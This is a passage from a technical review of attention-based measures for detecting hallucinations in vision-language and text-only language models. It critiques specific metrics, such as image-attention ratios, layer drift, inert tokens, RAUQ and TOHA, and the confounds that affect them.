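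Position in the caption confounds the comparison. Longer text lowers VAR, and hallucinations may become more common late in a caption for unrelated reasons, such as the model having already mentioned the obvious objects. Low VAR would then correlate with hallucination even if it did not contribute to it. Li, Liu and colleagues express position as a fraction of the caption's length, which aligns captions of different lengths but leaves this problem in place. As with VHD, comparisons using VAR or SVAR need to be at similar positions, or researchers could first subtract the average for each position.

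### Drift through the layers

Attention can also move between layers while the model is choosing a single word. In *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked this movement in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 COCO images. They called a head "visually sensitive" if its attention to the image was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, and "insensitive" if it was more than one standard deviation below. Sensitive heads in the middle layers focused on task-relevant regions. Insensitive heads in the first layer attended to background and uninformative positions, which the researchers treated as noise.

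The researchers used these two patterns as reference maps and correlated each layer's average map with both. Towards the final layers, correlation with the middle-layer map fell and correlation with the first-layer noise rose. Some late layers had lower entropy than the middle ones but still resembled the first layer. Their attention had become concentrated without returning to the relevant region, which would have looked like an improvement if the researchers had measured only entropy.

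These curves are averages over the 100 images, so they describe how attention usually moves. Attention may drift off the object in the late layers because earlier layers have already passed on the information, in which case the same drift would precede correct words. A few patches can also dominate this kind of correlation. If one patch has half the weight in both maps and the rest is spread thinly over the others, the correlation will be above 0.99 even if the two maps have nothing else in common. A rank correlation would be less vulnerable to this.

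Instead of a gradual return, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, look for sudden jumps. They average the heads in each layer, rescale the result to sum to one over the image, and calculate the KL divergence from the layer before:

$$K_l=\sum_i p_l(i)\log\frac{p_l(i)}{p_{l-1}(i)}$$

On 5,000 COCO images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had larger jumps for hallucinated objects than for grounded ones, especially around layers 8 to 16. But $K_l$ measures only the size of a change. If attention shifts from an even spread over 576 patches to the 20 patches that show the dog, $K_l$ is 3.36, even though a correct answer needs that shift.

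The pattern across layers seems to be much more useful than the largest jump. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, a detector that used all 31 jumps had an AUROC of 88.0%, while a version that used only the largest had 72.7%. The full detector also used the word's probability before and after masking the most-attended part of the image. It reached 85.7% with the jumps alone and 72.8% with the probabilities alone. The largest-jump version may also have used these probabilities, in which case the largest jump added nothing to them.

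Wen and colleagues also measured each layer's distance from the first layer, which is closer to Yang, Yuan and colleagues' idea. Using this distance instead of the jumps between adjacent layers lowered the detector's AUROC on the Pascal VOC image collection only slightly for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 94.9% to 93.2%, but more for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 92.1% to 86.3%.

### Sinks and inert tokens

The six background patches in the invented example have real counterparts. The earlier test for attention sinks looks for extreme values in two dimensions of a token's hidden state. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to find an overlapping group of background tokens, which they call inert tokens. The lens gives the same meaningless string, such as "kwiet", for an inert token in layer after layer. For a useful patch, it gives nonsense in the early layers and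 then a fitting word, such as "phone" after layer 20.

To find inert image tokens automatically, the researchers take the most frequent word in each token's readings. They score the word on how much it dominates those readings, how often it is also the most frequent word for other tokens, and how much attention the token receives during the first ten steps of generation. Words with exceptionally high average scores go on a list, and a token counts as inert if listed words make up a large enough share of its readings.

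About 1% of image tokens were inert, but 75% of these were among the 5% that received the most attention. The method partly guarantees this result, since attention helps determine which words go on the list. The hidden-state test missed 43% of the inert tokens, so removing sinks with that test alone would leave many of them in place. Location is also an unreliable guide, since 79% of inert tokens were in the background, compared with 69% of randomly chosen tokens.

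The Hijacked Attention Ratio (HAR) is the share of a head's image attention that goes to inert tokens:

$$\text{HAR}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{inert}}a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i}$$

Chen and colleagues calculated it for the 300 heads with the most image attention. It was higher for hallucinated words than for grounded ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. They plot the distributions but give no average difference, so other studies can't compare the size of the gap with their own results. The problem was mildest in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used for most other findings in this field, and most severe in Shikra.

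Because HAR is a proportion, a head that almost ignores the image can have an excellent score. A companion measure, the Non-Hijacked Visual Attention Ratio (NHAR), adds up the weights on all image tokens that are not inert, so it equals $\text{VAR}\cdot(1-\text{HAR})$. Suppose one head gives the image 40% of its attention, with three quarters of that going to inert tokens, and another gives the image 20%, with a tenth of that going to inert tokens. The first head has the higher VAR, but the second has the higher NHAR, at 0.18 compared with 0.10.

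Attention that avoids inert tokens can still fall on irrelevant ones. In one of the paper's examples, an irrelevant image token drew an unusually large share of attention without showing the fixed-word pattern, so HAR would have counted that attention as useful.

"Inert" may also be too strong. Masking these tokens barely affected POPE scores, but reducing attention to them during captioning, on top of the paper's main correction, raised CHAIR-S from 18.2% to between 19.0% and 20.2%. On 500 captions, that is a difference of only four to ten captions, which is too small to show that the tokens are useful. But the result gives no reason to think that suppressing them helps.

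### Too spread out or too sparse?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues associate hallucination with attention that is too diffuse, while Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, attribute it to "pathological sparsity in visual attention". The two papers measure different things, so these claims are not opposites. D-LEAF's entropy concerns how attention spreads over image tokens, while Wang and colleagues' sparsity concerns how many heads attend to the image at all.

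Within a single layer, image attention can be diffuse across patches and sparse across heads. If two of 32 heads spread half their attention evenly over the whole image and the other 30 put none there, the entropy over the patches is at its maximum of 6.36. Dividing each head's VAR by the layer's total and calculating the entropy of those shares measures sparsity in the same units. The result is 0.69, far below the 3.47 that 32 heads with equal VAR would give.

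Wang and colleagues found that most heads in LLaVA-1.5 gave the image almost no attention at the question mark of POPE questions that led to hallucinated answers. However, Yang, Yuan and colleagues found a similar concentration in a small set of heads when they mapped LLaVA-1.5-7B's image attention in general, so this sparsity may be normal for the model.

Wang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers using a third quantity, the length of each head's output vector. They measured it for the two, four or eight heads with the most image attention and the same number with the least. When the answer was wrong, the first group had shorter output vectors than usual and the second had longer ones. Output length depends on a head's value vectors as well as its attention weights, so this result does not show that attention becomes sparser when the model hallucinates. Calculating both entropies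 for the same hallucinated and grounded words would test the two claims directly.

The table shows how each measure should change when a model hallucinates. Researchers inferred the directions marked "Proposed" from general attention patterns, and no direct comparison described here supports them.

| Measure | Expected change | Layers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Lower | 5–18 | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B |
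| VAR along the caption | Lower | Average of all | Mainly LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Entropy of the average map | Higher | Calculated for each layer | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Entropy of the map of maximums | Higher | Calculated for each layer | MiniGPT-4, Shikra |
| Correlation with first-layer noise | Higher (proposed) | Final layers | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Jump between adjacent layers | Higher | Around 8–16 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
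| HAR | Higher | The 300 heads with most image attention | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, MiniGPT-4, Shikra |
| Number of heads attending to the image | Lower (proposed) | All | LLaVA-1.5 |

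## Testing whether the signals go with hallucination in image description

In the basic test, researchers have a model describe a set of COCO images, use CHAIR to sort the objects it names into grounded and hallucinated ones, and record the attention when the model is about to generate each object word. If a measure goes with hallucination, its average should differ between the two groups of words, even after the researchers match them for other things that affect attention, such as how late they come in the caption. Most studies skip this matching. When one research team did it, the best-documented gap largely disappeared.

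COCO's annotators missed some objects, so CHAIR counts some correct words as hallucinated. If a tenth of the words labelled as hallucinated are really correct and behave like other correct words, the measured gap between the two groups of words will be a tenth smaller than the true one.

### Less attention to the image

Jiang and colleagues give the fullest account of an unmatched comparison. They asked four models to describe the pictures in detail, always took the most likely next word, and kept only the first token of each object name. The table converts their SVAR averages into the share of attention on the image, averaged over heads and layers. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from their t-tests.

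| Model | Layers | Grounded words | Hallucinated words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 10.7% | 7.6% | 0.92 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 18.8% | 13.9% | 0.81 |
| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 53.3% | 49.4% | 0.63 |

A gap of 0.9 means that a random grounded word gets more image attention than a random hallucinated one about three times in four. The p-value for LLaVA-1.5-7B, around 10⁻²¹³, overstates the certainty, because the t-test treats all 6,239 words as independent even though each picture supplied about three of them. But even if the three words from a picture gave no more information than one, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance.

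Shikra gives the image about half its attention even when it names something that isn't there. That is four times the share that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives for objects that are present, so a low share can only be a warning sign relative to what is normal for the model. (It is also a warning sign only for captions, since the relation can run the other way for POPE's yes/no questions.)

*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* similarly reports that hallucinations were frequent when attention to the image was low relative to attention to the text. A plain ratio of image attention to text attention falls as the caption gets longer, as VAR does, but more steeply. In the earlier example with equal logits, it drops from 9.6 to 3.6 after 100 more tokens.

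### Heads on different objects

Jiang and colleagues rely on heatmaps from seven pictures to assess whether the heads disagree, which the table does not measure. For each picture, they compare a grounded word with a hallucinated one. In a beach scene, the heads attend to the frisbee for "frisbee", but to a tree, a person and a tent for "cars". In a bedroom, the heads attend to a leg, some clothes and a cup for "book".

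These examples suggest cross-head disagreement, but they are limited evidence for it. Each of the six supplementary pictures shows only four of the 448 heads in layers 5 to 18. The four heads come from different layers (11, 16 and 17 for the beach scene), so the contrast could be between layers rather than between heads in the same layer.

The choice of words is also a problem. In all six supplementary captions, the hallucinated word comes after the grounded one. Four of the seven hallucinated words are plural (people, traffic lights, cars and backpacks), compared with one of the seven grounded words (bicycles). The heads may therefore disagree because of the word's position in the caption or because it is plural.

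*SAKED* has even less evidence of this kind. The four figures behind its three claims about instability each show a single example, although Li, Kong and colleagues describe their analyses as extensive. Three involve the hallucinated word "people", and the fourth involves "statues".

The claim about heads rests on the comparison of "bus" with "people" and on the "statues" example, in which overlap between heads was lowest in the final layer. The claim about layers rests on the "people" example. Li, Kong and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's word probabilities at each layer, then measured how much they changed between successive layers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The change was sharpest around layer 28. But the model's leading candidates were "passengers", "people", "bus" and "ben", and this measure would count a shift from "passengers"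 to "people" as instability even though both words could describe the same thing.

Their third claim is that attention jumps between neighbouring words when the model hallucinates. The heads stayed on much the same part of the picture for "yellow", "bus" and "driving", but moved elsewhere for "people". We would expect this from the grammar, because "yellow" and "bus" describe one object, while a noun that introduces something new should shift attention whether or not the thing is in the picture. A fair comparison would use "people" in a caption of a street with people in it.

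Among these studies, only Li, Liu and colleagues test disagreement quantitatively. They ranked the object words by $D$, divided the ranking into equal groups, and calculated the hallucination rate and the model's predictive entropy for each group. Predictive entropy measures plain uncertainty, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

The hallucination rate was higher in groups where the heads disagreed more (higher $D$). Predictive entropy was also higher in these groups, for both real and hallucinated words. The researchers estimated the margin of error for the entropy averages with a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 random samples from their data with replacement and measuring how much the averages varied.

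This is much better evidence than a heatmap, but its strength is hard to judge because Li, Liu and colleagues plot the rates and report small p-values without stating the size of the correlation. The paper's appendices add no figures for this test. A small p-value does not show that a correlation is strong. With as many words as Jiang and colleagues had, a correlation of 0.05 would give p < 0.0001 while accounting for only 0.25% of the variation. The hallucination rates for the lowest and highest groups, with their margins of error, would settle how useful the measure is.

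A bootstrap also measures only sampling error. If hallucinated words come later in captions and $D$ rises late in captions for a reason unrelated to hallucination, all 2,000 samples will contain the same misleading association. Words from one caption are related, so the resampling should draw whole captions rather than individual words, or the margins will be too narrow.

### Equal attention, different content

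*Same Attention, Different Truths* challenges the attention gap most directly. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and measured how much of each word's attention went to the image in each of the 32 layers. For object words, this share was high in the first one or two layers, low in layers 3 to 19, highest in layers 20 to 27, and lower again in the last layers. For other words, it was low after the first two layers.

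In layers 20 to 27, real and hallucinated objects drew about the same amount of attention. The *Same Attention, Different Truths* supplement reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using the layers where each model attended most to the image. The sample was probably large enough to be informative, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If the captions named objects at the rate Jiang and colleagues found, 500 of them would contain about 460 hallucinated words and 1,100 grounded ones. That would usually be enough to detect a gap one-fifth the size of the one they found.

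The researchers then used the logit lens to find out what the attended patches contained. This method applies the model's output matrix to each patch's hidden state to get a rough reading in words. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the most attended patches decoded to "suit" and "lug", fragments of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it wrote "cell phone" for an image with no phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground, which decoded to nothing matching a phone.

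To check for this mismatch automatically, the researchers decoded the three most attended image tokens and flagged a word if none of them yielded that word or one close in meaning. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this caught 80% of hallucinated words, and 79% of the words it flagged were hallucinated. For up to a fifth of hallucinated words, at least one of these tokens decoded to the absent object, which suggests that the model had already misread the image before it generated the word.

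A failure to decode is also weaker evidence than a successful match. The output matrix is suited to the final layer, so an earlier hidden state can hold information in a form that the lens doesn't reveal. In Qwen2-VL, the lens gave meaningful words only in the last one or two layers, and the check performed worse on this model than on the other three.

### Masking the attended patches

*Same Attention, Different Truths* also tested whether the attended patches caused the hallucination. For each hallucinated word, it averaged attention over layers 20 to 27, covered the most attended patches in the picture, and had the model write a new caption.

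In about two thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared. The researchers call this "visual uncertainty", meaning that something ambiguous in the picture prompts the wrong word. The model mistook folds of clothing and small shadows for a handbag, and distant grass or blurry texture for a bicycle. The logit lens gave "bottle" for the first region and "truck" or "motor" for the second.

In the remaining third, the object stayed in the caption and attention moved to another part of the picture. The researchers attribute these cases to a "contextual prior", meaning that the scene leads the model to predict the object. The model mentioned a microwave in a kitchen that had none while attending to a region that decoded as "vent", and a chair in a bedroom while attending to one that decoded as "lamp". The lens decoded these regions correctly, but the model, following the scene, named the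 wrong object anyway. The researchers describe attention in these cases as a routine in which the model picks a region more or less arbitrarily because it has to attend somewhere before naming an object.

The roughly 2:1 split probably depends on the procedure. The model rewrites the whole caption after the masking, and a small change early on can alter the rest. In the bicycle example, the new caption was shorter and omitted a parked car as well as the bicycle. In another example, the new caption mentioned several toothbrushes instead of bottles around a sink. Masking the same number of random patches would show how many hallucinations disappear regardless of which patches are covered, and those shouldn't count as visual uncertainty.

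The experiment could also err in the other direction. If two blurry areas both look like a handbag, covering one leaves the other, and the experiment would wrongly attribute the hallucination to context. Covering more patches would move some cases from one category to the other. Still, *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* supports the idea that many hallucinations depend on very little of the picture. Removing about 1.5% of the image tokens, or roughly nine of LLaVA-1.5's 576, reduced hallucinations effectively.

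If the two categories are real, they should differ in the attention measures. When an ambiguous patch causes the error, the heads could all focus on that patch, so $D$ could be low. When the object comes from context, the heads have no particular patch to converge on, so $D$ might be high. Disagreement would then be a warning sign mainly for errors that come from context, which are the smaller group. This difference might also explain why Li, Liu and colleagues found two peaks in attention entropy for hallucinated words and one for grounded words, but nobody has yet compared $D$ or entropy between the two categories in these studies.

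### Whether the layers explain the conflict

Jiang and colleagues found a clear gap in layers 5 to 18, and *Same Attention, Different Truths* found none in layers 20 to 27. Jiang and colleagues count LLaVA's layers from 0 and the other team counts from 1, so layers 20 to 27 are layers 19 to 26 in Jiang and colleagues' numbering, which start right after the layers where they found the gap. Jiang and colleagues think these are the layers in which the model interprets visual information after collecting it.

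Both findings could therefore be right. Grounded words might collect more from the image in the earlier stage, and the difference might disappear by the later one. The papers also disagree less than they seem to about how much the earlier layers attend to the image. Jiang and colleagues call that attention high and the other team calls it low, but an average share of 12% could fit either description.

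The layer-by-layer graphs in *Same Attention, Different Truths* don't rule this out. The curves for real and hallucinated objects look highly similar throughout the model, but the vertical axis runs from 0 to 1, so the gap of about 0.03 that Jiang and colleagues measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B would barely show. The paper's numerical comparison covered only the later layers, so it doesn't test for a gap in the earlier ones.

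Equal averages can also hide differences between heads, because the average may not change if some heads attend more to the image when the model hallucinates and others attend less. Jiang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the VAR of every head in four ranges of layers. Layers 5 to 18 gave the best results, but the other ranges also carried information about hallucination.

So the layers are a reasonable explanation for the conflict, but this explanation may not be needed, because the gap in the earlier layers has its own problem.

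### Position and repeated mentions

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured image attention in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO images. Across all positions in the caption, grounded objects drew more image attention than hallucinated ones, which is the familiar result. But image attention falls as the caption goes on, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. When the researchers compared words at the same position, hallucinated words drew as much attention as grounded ones, or more, at most positions.

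This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each subgroup. To see how this can happen, suppose there are 100 words of each kind.

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 14% (80 words) | 7% (20 words) | 12.6% |
| Hallucinated | 15% (20 words) | 8% (80 words) | 9.4% |

Hallucinated words get more image attention than correct words both early and late in the description, but their overall average is lower because most of them come late, where words get less image attention. The overall averages are close to those Jiang and colleagues measured, so word position alone could produce a gap of that size.

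A model also attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than in later mentions, perhaps because its own text already contains the word. Captions often return to real objects but usually mention a hallucinated one only once, so a larger share of hallucinated mentions are first mentions. This raises their average attention to the image at a given position. When Zohrabi and colleagues separated first mentions from later ones and also compared words at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

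Attention in the earlier layers is then roughly equal, much as in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. This casts doubt on the idea that hallucinations arise because the model attends too little to the image, although position and repetition remain useful for predicting which words are wrong.

Zohrabi and colleagues' result may not carry over to VAR, because they averaged attention over only the 20 image patches with the most attention for each word, whereas VAR adds up attention over all 576. If more of the image attention for hallucinated words falls on a few sink tokens, their top-20 average could match that of grounded words even though their total is lower. Repeating the analysis with VAR would settle this.

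The two teams also seem to have counted different words. Hallucinated words make up 30% of Jiang and colleagues' sample but less than 16% of Zohrabi and colleagues', although both teams used the same model and almost identical prompts. This may be because Jiang and colleagues left out repeated mentions of real objects. In that case, their gap could still be due to position but not to repetition.

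None of these studies applied the same controls to $D$. Renormalising each head's attention over the image removes the direct effect of a falling image share, but $D$ can still depend on position. Late in a caption, a head may give the image so little attention that its renormalised map is mostly noise, and 32 noisy maps will disagree. This is a serious possibility because the hallucinated words in Li, Liu and colleagues' data clustered late in the text, where image attention was low. Dividing the words into bands by position before ranking them by $D$ would be a simple check.

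### Size and number of objects

Grounded words often name large things in the foreground, while hallucinated ones tend to name small things that a scene might contain, such as a book or a cup. Size could affect $D$ in either direction. Suppose each head puts all its image attention on one patch of the object. $D$ can't exceed 0.69 if the object covers two patches, but it can reach 3.47 if the object covers 32 or more. But small objects are also harder to find, and heads that miss them may attend to different parts of the picture, which would raise $D$.

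It also matters how many instances of an object the picture contains, since attention may scatter for the word "people" even when the picture is full of them. Zohrabi and colleagues' control for repetition doesn't address this, because it concerns only how often the caption mentions an object.

Researchers can compare the same word in different pictures, such as "chair" when there is a chair and when there is none. This keeps the object's usual size and the word's frequency the same. They can't match hallucinated and grounded mentions by the object's actual size or number, since an absent object has neither, but they can use COCO's outlines to split the grounded cases by area and number of instances. If $D$ is as high for "people" in a real crowd as for hallucinated "people", it is measuring the presence of a crowd rather than hallucination.

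Such a test would need more data than these studies used. Jiang and colleagues' 1,842 hallucinated words average 23 for each of COCO's 80 object categories, and many categories would have only a few cases left after matching for position and first mention. A regression that includes all these factors would use the data better, though it has to assume a form for each factor's effect.

### Plain uncertainty

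Heads may also disagree because the model is unsure what to write next. Li, Liu and colleagues' results suggest this, since predictive entropy rose with $D$ even among correct words. If so, $D$ could rank words well without adding information beyond the probabilities the model already produces.

For example, suppose a model is uncertain about 100 words, half of which are hallucinated, and confident about another 100, a tenth of which are hallucinated. Heads disagree strongly on 80 of the uncertain words and 20 of the confident ones, but within each group disagreement is unrelated to whether a word is hallucinated. Of the 100 words with strong disagreement, 42 will be hallucinated, compared with 18 of the other 100. The hallucination rate would clearly rise with $D$, but anyone who already knew how uncertain the model was would learn nothing more from $D$.

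Li, Liu and colleagues grouped words by $D$, and their graph shows that hallucinated words had higher predictive entropy than real ones within those groups, so uncertainty carries information that disagreement does not. Testing whether disagreement also adds information beyond uncertainty would require grouping words by predictive entropy and checking whether $D$ still differs between real and hallucinated ones.

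Zohrabi and colleagues' detector gives some indirect evidence that attention adds useful information. It combines features of individual heads with the model's confidence, the word's position and whether the object has come up before. They tested it by using its scores to choose or edit captions. Removing the features of individual heads raised CHAIR-S by 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on how the model generated the captions. That amounts to 6 to 21 more captions with a hallucination out of 500. Removing the position and repetition features raised CHAIR-S more in all three settings, by 4.0 to 26.2 points.

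The head features measure how much attention each head gives its top 20 patches and how evenly it spreads attention among them, but not where those patches are. Two heads that attend to opposite corners of a picture can have identical features, so the result supports using individual heads but doesn't test disagreement between heads.

Even if $D$ added nothing to predictive entropy as a predictor of hallucination, disagreement between heads could still be part of the cause. If heads that attend to different objects leave a mixed hidden state, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, that mixture would probably make the model uncertain as well as wrong. Controlling for uncertainty would then remove the effect the researchers were looking for. This makes no difference for a detector, because a signal that duplicates the output probabilities is of little use whether or not it reflects a cause. To find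 out whether disagreement causes the uncertainty or merely accompanies it, researchers would have to change what the heads attend to and see whether the word changes.

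## Signals in text-only language models

The heads in a text-only model attend to the question, any accompanying passage and the answer so far. Researchers have no image regions against which to check this attention, and usually nobody has marked which tokens the right answer should depend on.

Attention-based detectors for text use the shape of attention, such as how concentrated it is or how much of it goes to the previous word. Most of them score whole answers. An attention measure is useful only if it adds information to the signals already available from the model's token probabilities. These include perplexity, which is low when the model gave a high probability to each token it wrote, and the entropy of the model's predictions.

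Three of the four methods below measure heads individually and then combine the results. The fourth, proposed in *CoFact* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares heads with each other, but it is a correction method rather than a detector. Most of the positive results on text are therefore not evidence about cross-head disagreement. None of the four methods uses the cross-head KL or SoftIoU measures from the image studies.

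### Distance from an even spread

The simplest approach comes from van Dijk, in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. At each step of the answer, it takes a head's attention weights $a_i$ over all $n$ tokens in view and calculates their KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which would give every token $1/n$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\log\frac{a_i}{1/n}=\log n\sum_i a_i+\sum_i a_i\log a_i=\log n-E$$

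The weights sum to one, so the first term is $\log n$, and $E$ is the entropy of the head's attention. Averaging over the answer gives one number per head. A logistic regression then combines these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct, with a penalty that sets most heads' coefficients to zero.

The $\log n$ causes trouble. If a head always spreads its attention evenly over five tokens, its entropy is always 1.61, but its divergence is 1.79 with 30 tokens in view and 2.48 with 60. The head has not changed, yet it looks more concentrated because there is more text for it to ignore. The regression inherits the problem. If head $h$ has coefficient $w_h$, the combined score is

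$$\sum_h w_h(\log n-E_h)=\log n\sum_h w_h-\sum_h w_hE_h$$

so unless the coefficients happen to cancel out, the detector is partly measuring length.

Van Dijk tested whether length alone predicts correctness in Llama-3.2-3B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.36 and prompt length 0.44, which the paper describes as near chance or weakly reversed. But wrong answers tended to be longer, and an AUROC of 0.36 is as informative as 0.64 once the sign is flipped. The attention detector reached about 0.86 in comparable tests, so length cannot fully explain its performance. A cleaner design would include $\log n$ as a separate feature in the regression and measure how much the entropies add.

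| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions, multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These AUROCs are high, but the TruthfulQA figures come from only 272 questions per run, and Mistral-7B alone supplies 1,024 features. The only comparison with token probabilities is on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, where the detector scored 0.78, perplexity 0.55, and a score based on maximum entropy 0.62. The comparison is unfair because Van Dijk copied the baselines from another paper, which tested an earlier version of the model, and because the regression was trained on about 1,600 labelled answers, while perplexity needs none. The detector had no advantage over other trained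 detectors on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, where a probe on the hidden states scored 0.850.

The divergences had an AUROC of 0.87 when calculated on the answer, and 0.77 when calculated on the prompt alone, before the model had written anything. A good part of the signal therefore probably reflects how hard the question is for the model, rather than something going wrong at a particular word.

### Whether wrong answers have narrower or wider attention

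Van Dijk's paper gives two opposing intuitions about attention when a model lacks the knowledge to answer. The model might fail to pick out relevant tokens and spread its attention almost uniformly, which would make divergence low. Or it might concentrate its attention on misleading tokens, which would make divergence high. The main finding favours the second intuition, because divergence tended to be higher for wrong answers, with the difference mostly in the top few percent of values.

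This may not be a general rule. Wrong answers were longer, and length alone raises divergence. If the extremes carry the signal, keeping only each head's maximum should work well, but it lowered the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795. The regression doesn't resolve the question, because it can give each head a positive or negative coefficient.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, choose the opposite sign in advance. They measure how much a head's attention weights would change if its logits changed slightly. This equals $1-\sum_i a_i^2$, which is 0 when one token gets all the attention and approaches 1 as attention spreads. They propose that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so widely spread attention at answer time suggests that the model is handling unfamiliar material. Across five checkpoints of a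 small model, OLMo-2-1B, the value fell on facts that the model was learning, though the pooled change was only 0.0035.

This measure, averaged over all heads without training or labels, had a mean AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, compared with 0.646 for token entropy. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, token entropy was the best of the untrained scores.

Both teams could be right about their own measures. Suppose a head attends evenly to 5 of 30 tokens for a right answer and to 10 of 120 for a wrong one. Its entropy rises from 1.61 to 2.30, which means attention has spread out. Its divergence from uniform also rises, from 1.79 to 2.48, which means attention has become more concentrated by van Dijk's measure. The measure of Ostmeier and colleagues, which has no $\log n$ term, rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

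Differences between models may also matter. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested models on TruthfulQA and on real search queries from NQ-Open. They found more diffuse attention for hallucinated answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B showed little or no change in entropy, but tokens in their hallucinated answers attended more to themselves. This seems to conflict with the results of Ostmeier and colleagues, whose measure was the best untrained score on all three Qwen3 models they tested, including the 32B one. The difference in datasets may explain the conflict. For now, more diffuse attention is the better guess for a wrong answer, but anyone using the signal should check its direction on their own model.

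### Attention to the preceding token

When asked what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*, Llama-3.1-8B answered a falcon, while the reference answer is gloves and a dagger. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) measured how much each new token in the answer attended to the one before it. Head 25 in layer 29 gave the preceding token a fairly high weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight fell sharply. The other heads gave the preceding token little weight throughout. The weight is computed from the new token, so the drop appears only after the model has written the wrong word.

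Their detector, RAUQ, follows one head per layer, so it measures single heads. It picks the head that gives the preceding token the most attention on average over the answer. This requires no labels, but it also means that the method selects heads with a habit of looking one token back, whether or not they respond to errors. With $P_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $a_i$ for the selected head's weight on the preceding token, the confidence in each token is

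$$c_1=P_1,\qquad c_i=\alpha P_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

The layer's uncertainty is the average of $-\log c_i$, and RAUQ's score is the highest value among the middle layers (10 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B). The constant $\alpha$ is 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. With that value, if the previous token had a confidence of 0.8, the new token has a probability of 0.9, and the head gives the previous token an attention weight of 0.7, the new token's confidence is 0.63. If the weight drops to 0.1, confidence falls to 0.24, even though the new token's probability is still 0.9.

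Answer length also affects the uncertainty score. If a model is certain of every token and the attention weight stays at 0.7, its confidence scores over five tokens are 1, 0.76, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.51. A one-token answer therefore gets an uncertainty of 0 and a five-token answer gets 0.40, even though neither contains an error.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested question answering, summarization and translation on four models of 7 to 10 billion parameters. RAUQ's mean AUROC was 0.716, against 0.710 for perplexity and 0.685 for the probability of the whole sequence. The gap looks larger on their main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves when the most uncertain answers are discarded. A ratio of 0 means no more improvement than discarding answers at random, and 1 means the largest possible improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ scored 0.413, perplexity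 0.370 and sequence probability 0.342.

Attention was useful here for adjusting the token probabilities but was a poor substitute for them. Removing the attention weight from the formula lowered the ratio to 0.330, below plain perplexity, while a score built only on the selected heads' attention reached just 0.144.

The falcon example makes RAUQ look better than it was on TruthfulQA, the dataset the example comes from. RAUQ did worse there than perplexity on three of the four models, narrowly on Llama-3.1-8B (0.364 against 0.377) and badly on Qwen2.5-7B (−0.020 against 0.156). The signal also seems to be how much attention the preceding token gets, rather than whether that is less than usual. The researchers tried three ways of comparing each weight with the average of earlier ones, which should have helped if a sudden drop were the key signal, but the prediction rejection ratio on Llama-3.1-8B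 fell from 0.413 to 0.366, 0.361 and 0.289.

### How firmly an answer hangs on its prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a detector designed for models that answer from a supplied text. TOHA treats one head's attention as a graph in which the tokens are points and the distance between two tokens is $1-w$, where $w$ is the attention weight between them. It sets distances within the prompt to zero, then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. That total length is the "topological divergence", and dividing it by the number of answer tokens gives a score from 0 to 1.

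If the first token of a two-token answer gives a weight of 0.8 to a word in the prompt, and the second token gives a weight of 0.7 to the first, the links have lengths 0.2 and 0.3. The score is their average, 0.25. If the highest weight the first token gives any prompt word is instead 0.3, its link has length 0.7 and the score doubles to 0.5.

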